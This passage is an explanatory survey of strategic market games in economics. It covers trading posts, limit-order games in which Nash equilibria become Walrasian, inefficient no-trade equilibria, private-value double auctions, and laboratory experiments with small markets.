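| 10 | 125 | 130 | 123 and 121 |

Average bids were close to the Nash prediction in both cases and rose clearly with the size of the market. But with two students of each type, session averages ranged from 81 to 111. There were only three sessions per condition, so the data can't distinguish the Nash prediction of 125 from the price-taking prediction of 130.

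Market power reduced the students' payoffs. Each would have earned $13.72 per round under price-taking, compared with $11.58 in the Nash equilibrium with two traders of each type and $13.67 with ten. In the last five rounds, students earned on average about 84% of the price-taking payoff in the small markets and 95% in the large ones.

By the end, every student in these sessions chose to trade, which is unsurprising because staying out would have earned only 20 cents. Duffy and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. No single student can gain by leaving the no-trade equilibrium, but if one student of each type tries trading in the same round, both do better. A population that experiments a little should therefore move away from that equilibrium.

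In a third set of sessions, ten students of each type started with the holdings they would have after trading in the Nash equilibrium for ten students of each type, 135 units of one good and 75 of the other. In this market, the only equilibrium is not to trade, although everyone would gain if each student exchanged about five units. Only about a third of the students stayed out in the last five rounds, and those who traded sent about ten units on average. Duffy and colleagues suggest that students may have wanted to do something, or were trying to capture the gains that the equilibrium leaves unrealized. Small departures from equilibrium also reduce payoffs only slightly here.

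## Markets where traders name both prices and quantities

Unlike traders at a trading post, traders on a stock exchange can limit the price at which they trade by placing a limit order, such as "buy up to 10 units at 5 or less" or "sell up to 10 units at 5 or more". *Price-Quantity Strategic Market Games* (Dubey, 1982) showed that when traders use such orders, Nash equilibria coincide with Walrasian equilibria. The result requires only that at least two buyers and two sellers trade each good.

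Each good has its own market, which ranks buy orders from the highest price down and sell orders from the lowest price up. It carries out trades as long as the buyer's price is at least the seller's. Traders pay or receive the price they named. They can buy on credit, and penalties deter them from ordering more than they can pay for or deliver.

### Undercutting a rival

In the earlier market with two buyers and two sellers, a buyer's marginal value after x units is 1 − x and a seller's marginal cost is x. At the trading post, each person trades 0.20 units at a price of 0.40, and the traders realise only 64% of the possible gains.

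Suppose they try to reproduce this outcome with limit orders. Each buyer orders up to 0.20 units at 0.40, and each seller offers the same. At that price, seller 1 would like to sell 0.40 units, because their marginal cost is still below the price. They can do almost that well by cutting their price slightly:

| | Seller 1 offers | Seller 2 offers | Seller 1 sells | Seller 2 sells | Seller 1's profit |
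|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 at 0.40 | 0.20 at 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| After | 0.39 at 0.39 | 0.20 at 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.076 |

A buyer can do the same by bidding slightly more than the other buyer. So active traders who want to trade more at the going price can take over a rival's order by naming a slightly better price, and those who want to trade less can order less. In equilibrium, everyone must therefore trade exactly as much as they want at the going price, which makes the equilibrium Walrasian. Here each person trades 0.50 units at a price of 0.50. A seller who asked for more than 0.50 would find no buyer, and one who asked for less would earn less on every unit.

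At a trading post, seller 1 can't gain this way. Sending 0.39 units instead of 0.20 would raise the total supply from 0.40 to 0.59, lower everyone's price from 0.40 to 0.27, and cut seller 1's profit from 0.060 to 0.030. Seller 2 would still sell all 0.20 units, because a trading post never serves one seller before another.

Dubey also showed that the equilibria are strong, meaning that no group can gain by changing its orders together while everyone else's orders stay fixed. For instance, the two sellers can't profit from forming a cartel, because the buyers' bids stay at 0.50.

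Undercutting requires a rival, so a market with one buyer and one seller can be inefficient. Suppose both order 0.20 units at 0.40. Neither can trade more, because the other's order stops at 0.20. This is an equilibrium that wastes 36% of the possible gains. Dubey and Sondermann (2003), in *Perfect Competition in a Bilateral Monopoly*, note that with a single buyer and seller, Dubey's game can end in any allocation that leaves both at least as well off as not trading.

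### Why outcomes jump

In the example, a tiny price cut nearly doubles seller 1's sales. Benassy (1986), in *On Competitive Market Mechanisms*, studies when the Nash equilibria of games with prices and quantities are Walrasian. His necessary conditions show that such jumps in sales may be essential for this. His sufficient conditions have an economic meaning and link the idea of sellers undercutting each other to newer models of trade at non-Walrasian prices.

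Jumps help because they put a strategic trader in nearly the same position as a price-taker, who can trade more without worsening the price of what they already trade. If outcomes vary smoothly with everyone's orders, as at a trading post, a trader who wants a little more usually has to accept a slightly worse price on everything. With a jump, a tiny price concession brings a substantial extra quantity. Simultaneous first-price auctions have efficient pure equilibria for the same reason.

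### One buyer and one seller

A later result seems to contradict this. Dubey and Sondermann (2006), in *Perfect Competition in an Oligopoly (including Bilateral Monopoly)*, show that if orders must vary smoothly, every Nash equilibrium with trade in all markets is Walrasian, even with one buyer and one seller.

In their game, each trader submits a whole demand or supply curve, naming a price for each successive bit of the good. The curve can't have steps or kinks, and it can't stop at some quantity, so a seller must name a price for every further bit. Trade continues until the two sides' curves cross. Buyers pay, and sellers receive, the prices on their own curves.

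In equilibrium, all trade happens at the crossing price. Buyers pay at least this price for every unit, and sellers receive at most this price. But nobody may spend more than they earn from their sales, so total payments can't exceed total receipts. Both curves must then be flat up to the quantity traded.

Smoothness then rules out the wasteful equilibrium. Suppose the buyer and the seller trade 0.20 units at a price of 0.40. The seller's curve is flat at 0.40 up to 0.20 units and, because it is smooth, has to rise gradually from there, for example as 0.40 + (q − 0.20)² for quantity q. With this curve, the buyer can get 0.30 units by bidding 0.41, which raises their gain from 0.100 to 0.132, so the original trade is not an equilibrium.

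A steeper curve would not protect the seller. On any smooth curve, the price at first rises far more slowly than the quantity, so a small enough addition costs the buyer almost nothing on the units they already buy. The buyer therefore keeps adding units until their marginal value equals the price. The same argument applies to the seller, so the only equilibrium with trade is 0.50 units at 0.50. If the curve had a kink at 0.20, the price could rise fast enough to make even the smallest addition unprofitable.

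This agrees with Benassy's analysis because the smoothness applies to the orders, not to the outcome. At the equilibrium, both curves are flat at a price of 0.50. If the seller raised its curve slightly, the curves would no longer meet and trade would drop from 0.50 units to zero.

The two theorems also differ in where a trader gets the extra quantity. In Dubey's theorem it comes from a rival, so each side of the market needs two active traders. In Dubey and Sondermann's it comes from the other side's curve, so some trade in every market is enough. Their model adds a market maker with a tiny stock of each good, so that a buyer can get slightly more even if the sellers have sold everything they own. In equilibrium the market maker never trades.

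The smoothness must be compulsory, because if traders could also use ordinary limit orders, the buyer and the seller could go back to ordering only 0.20 units at 0.40. Dubey and Sondermann present their game as a mechanism someone could design, not as a description of existing markets.

### Offers that never meet

Neither theorem applies to a market without trade. If every seller asks for more than any buyer would pay, and every buyer bids less than any seller would accept, no trader can start a profitable trade by changing only their own offer.

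*Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example of an inefficient equilibrium. A buyer values a trade at 2 and the seller's cost is 0. Both name a price, and they trade only if the two prices are equal. Suppose the buyer offers −1 and the seller asks for 3. The buyer could trade only by paying 3 for something worth 2, and the seller only by paying 1 to give it away, so neither gains by changing their price. This Nash equilibrium has a welfare of 0 instead of the possible 2, so the price of anarchy is unbounded.

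Traders can reach this equilibrium through ordinary replies to each other's offers. If both prices start at 3, the buyer loses 1 and wants to stop the trade. Any offer other than 3 would stop it, so −1 works as well as 1.

Finster and colleagues exclude these equilibria by considering only those that are ε-tight, meaning that the buyer's and seller's prices differ by at most ε on every possible trade. In any equilibrium without trade in the example, the buyer offers at most 0, because the seller would accept a higher offer, and the seller asks for at least 2, because the buyer would accept a lower price. The prices are then at least 2 apart, so the equilibrium is not ε-tight if ε is below 2.

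The general model is a network of possible trades, each between one buyer and one seller, and the same person can buy in some trades and sell in others. Every competitive equilibrium gives an ε-tight Nash equilibrium. For each trade that takes place, both sides name its equilibrium price. For every other trade, the buyer names ε/2 less than the equilibrium price and the seller ε/2 more.

In the other direction, suppose we price each unused trade halfway between its two offers. Each side's price then changes by half the gap between the offers, so the two sides together could gain at most the whole gap by reconsidering that trade. Payments cancel when summed over everybody, as in the first welfare theorem, so the welfare loss is at most the sum of the gaps.

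When valuations satisfy a version of gross substitutes for people who both buy and sell, this sum also limits how far the halfway prices can be from competitive ones. If all values are whole numbers, an inefficient allocation loses at least 1 in total value, so a total gap below 1 guarantees full efficiency. For example, ten unused trades with gaps of 0.05 each have a total gap of 0.50. If all values are finite and the market has no competitive equilibrium, it also has no ε-tight equilibrium when ε is small enough.

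Traders may also fail to reach a tight equilibrium. Finster and colleagues study negotiations in which one person at a time responds to the current offers. That person matches the offers they want to accept and moves their price on each of the others one small step away. If this process stops, it has reached an ε-tight equilibrium. But in an example with one buyer, one seller and four possible trades, it can cycle forever, however small the steps are. Prices stay within one step of competitive levels, yet in two of the cycle's four stages the agreed trades have a total value of 0, while the best allocation is worth 1.

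Dubey and Sondermann instead distinguish markets that nobody wants to use from markets that are empty because traders have "taken it into their heads to send crazy orders". To tell them apart, they imagine a market maker who offers to buy and sell small amounts at a common price. An equilibrium without trade counts only if, at some such price, nobody would want to change their orders. For the trade worth 2, no such price exists, because the buyer would buy at any price below 2 and the seller would sell at any price above 0.

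Another solution is to let people trade repeatedly. *Welfare Theorems in a Market Game* (Liao and Zhu, 2022) studies a market that reopens at no cost as long as anyone still wants to trade. Before it closes for good, some traders can place orders first and others can respond. Suppose Alice has 1.60 in money and 0.40 units of a good, Bob has the reverse, and each has a utility equal to the square root of money times goods. Alice can offer to spend up to 0.60 at a price of at most 1. If Bob accepts, both end up with 1 of each, and each one's utility rises from 0.8 to 1. Without a price limit, Bob could take her 0.60 and give her almost none of the good in return.

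Liao and Zhu prove that for a standard class of preferences, and for nearly all total endowments, every equilibrium of this game is efficient, even with only two traders. They assume that traders make only trades that leave them better off. The outcome need not be Walrasian, because any efficient allocation that makes everyone better off than at the start is an equilibrium outcome.

### Private values

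So far traders have known each other's values. Suppose instead that one buyer knows only her value v and one seller knows only his cost c, where v and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two prices. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. They trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and their expected gains from trade are 27/32, or about 84%, of the maximum.

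With more traders, each has less influence on the price and less reason to misstate their value. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams proved in 1994 that with m buyers and m sellers whose values are independent, traders misstate their values by an amount of order 1/m and lose a share of the gains from trade of order 1/m². Doubling the traders on each side therefore cuts the lost share to roughly a quarter. As at trading posts with known values, the loss shrinks this fast because the missed trades are the least valuable.

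### Four traders in a laboratory

Real double auctions seem to need far fewer traders. In experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962 and 1982, groups of as few as eight traders who knew only their own values reached competitive prices and full efficiency. Martinelli, Wang and Zheng suggest in *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders* (2022) that people learn to act as if they knew everyone's values, so that Dubey's theorem, rather than the theory of private values, describes the outcome.

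Dubey's proof relies on divisible goods, while experiments use whole units. Martinelli and colleagues prove a version for whole units, in which buyers value each further unit no more than the one before and sellers' costs for each further unit never fall. When at least two units trade in every competitive equilibrium, all Nash equilibria with trade are competitive if and only if one side of the market has two traders who are willing to trade at every competitive price and the other side has two who meet a slightly weaker condition.

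One can check this from the values alone, without knowing who trades in equilibrium. A market can be competitive even with a single active seller. Suppose two sellers can each supply two units at a cost of 2 per unit, and two buyers value their first unit at 4 and 3 and their second at 1. One seller may sell both units at a price of 2 each. That seller could not sustain a higher price, because the other would undercut it.

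The experiment tested the smallest such market, with two buyers and two sellers. One buyer valued their first unit at $32 and the other buyer valued theirs at $19. Further units were worth at most $4 to either buyer. The two cheapest units cost $2 and $15 to supply, and the others cost $30. The efficient outcome is to trade two units, at any price between $15 and $19.

In half of the markets, each seller had one cheap unit, so every equilibrium with trade is efficient. In the other half, one seller had both cheap units. This seller gains $21 by selling both at $19 each, but $28 by selling only the unit that costs $2, at a price of $30. These markets therefore also have monopoly equilibria with a single trade, which achieve 88% of the possible gains.

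Some groups traded through a clearing house that followed Dubey's rules. Others traded in a continuous double auction, in which everyone saw all offers and could revise their own. Each of the 240 participants kept the same role for 20 rounds and knew only their own values. The table shows averages for the last ten rounds.

| Trading rule | Cheap units | Price | Units traded | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
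| Clearing house | One per seller | $15.73 | 1.17 | 69% |
| Clearing house | Both with one seller | $15.78 | 1.04 | 72% |
| Double auction | One per seller | $16.89 | 1.61 | 89% |
| Double auction | Both with one seller | $18.18 | 1.15 | 75% |

The theory predicted prices better than it predicted efficiency. With competing sellers, average prices were in the competitive range under both trading rules, but groups in the clearing house realised only 69% of the possible gains instead of the predicted 100%. Almost all the loss came from worthwhile trades that didn't happen. In these markets, only 3 of 199 trades involved a unit that should have stayed unsold.

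Monopoly power significantly reduced efficiency in the double auction but not in the clearing house. Monopoly pricing can't explain the whole loss, since even a monopoly equilibrium would be 88% efficient. In the clearing house, people had only one chance per round to guess an acceptable price and learned little from a failed attempt. Efficiency there was still rising when the experiment ended, so the long-run outcome is unclear.

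The high efficiency of double auctions may also have a simpler explanation than equilibrium play. Martinelli and colleagues cite 1993 simulations by Gode and Sunder in which computer traders achieved high efficiency by making random offers, restricted only so that they never traded at a loss. One reason is that the buyers and sellers with the most to gain tend to trade first. The same pattern appeared among the participants with competing sellers, most strongly in the first ten rounds.
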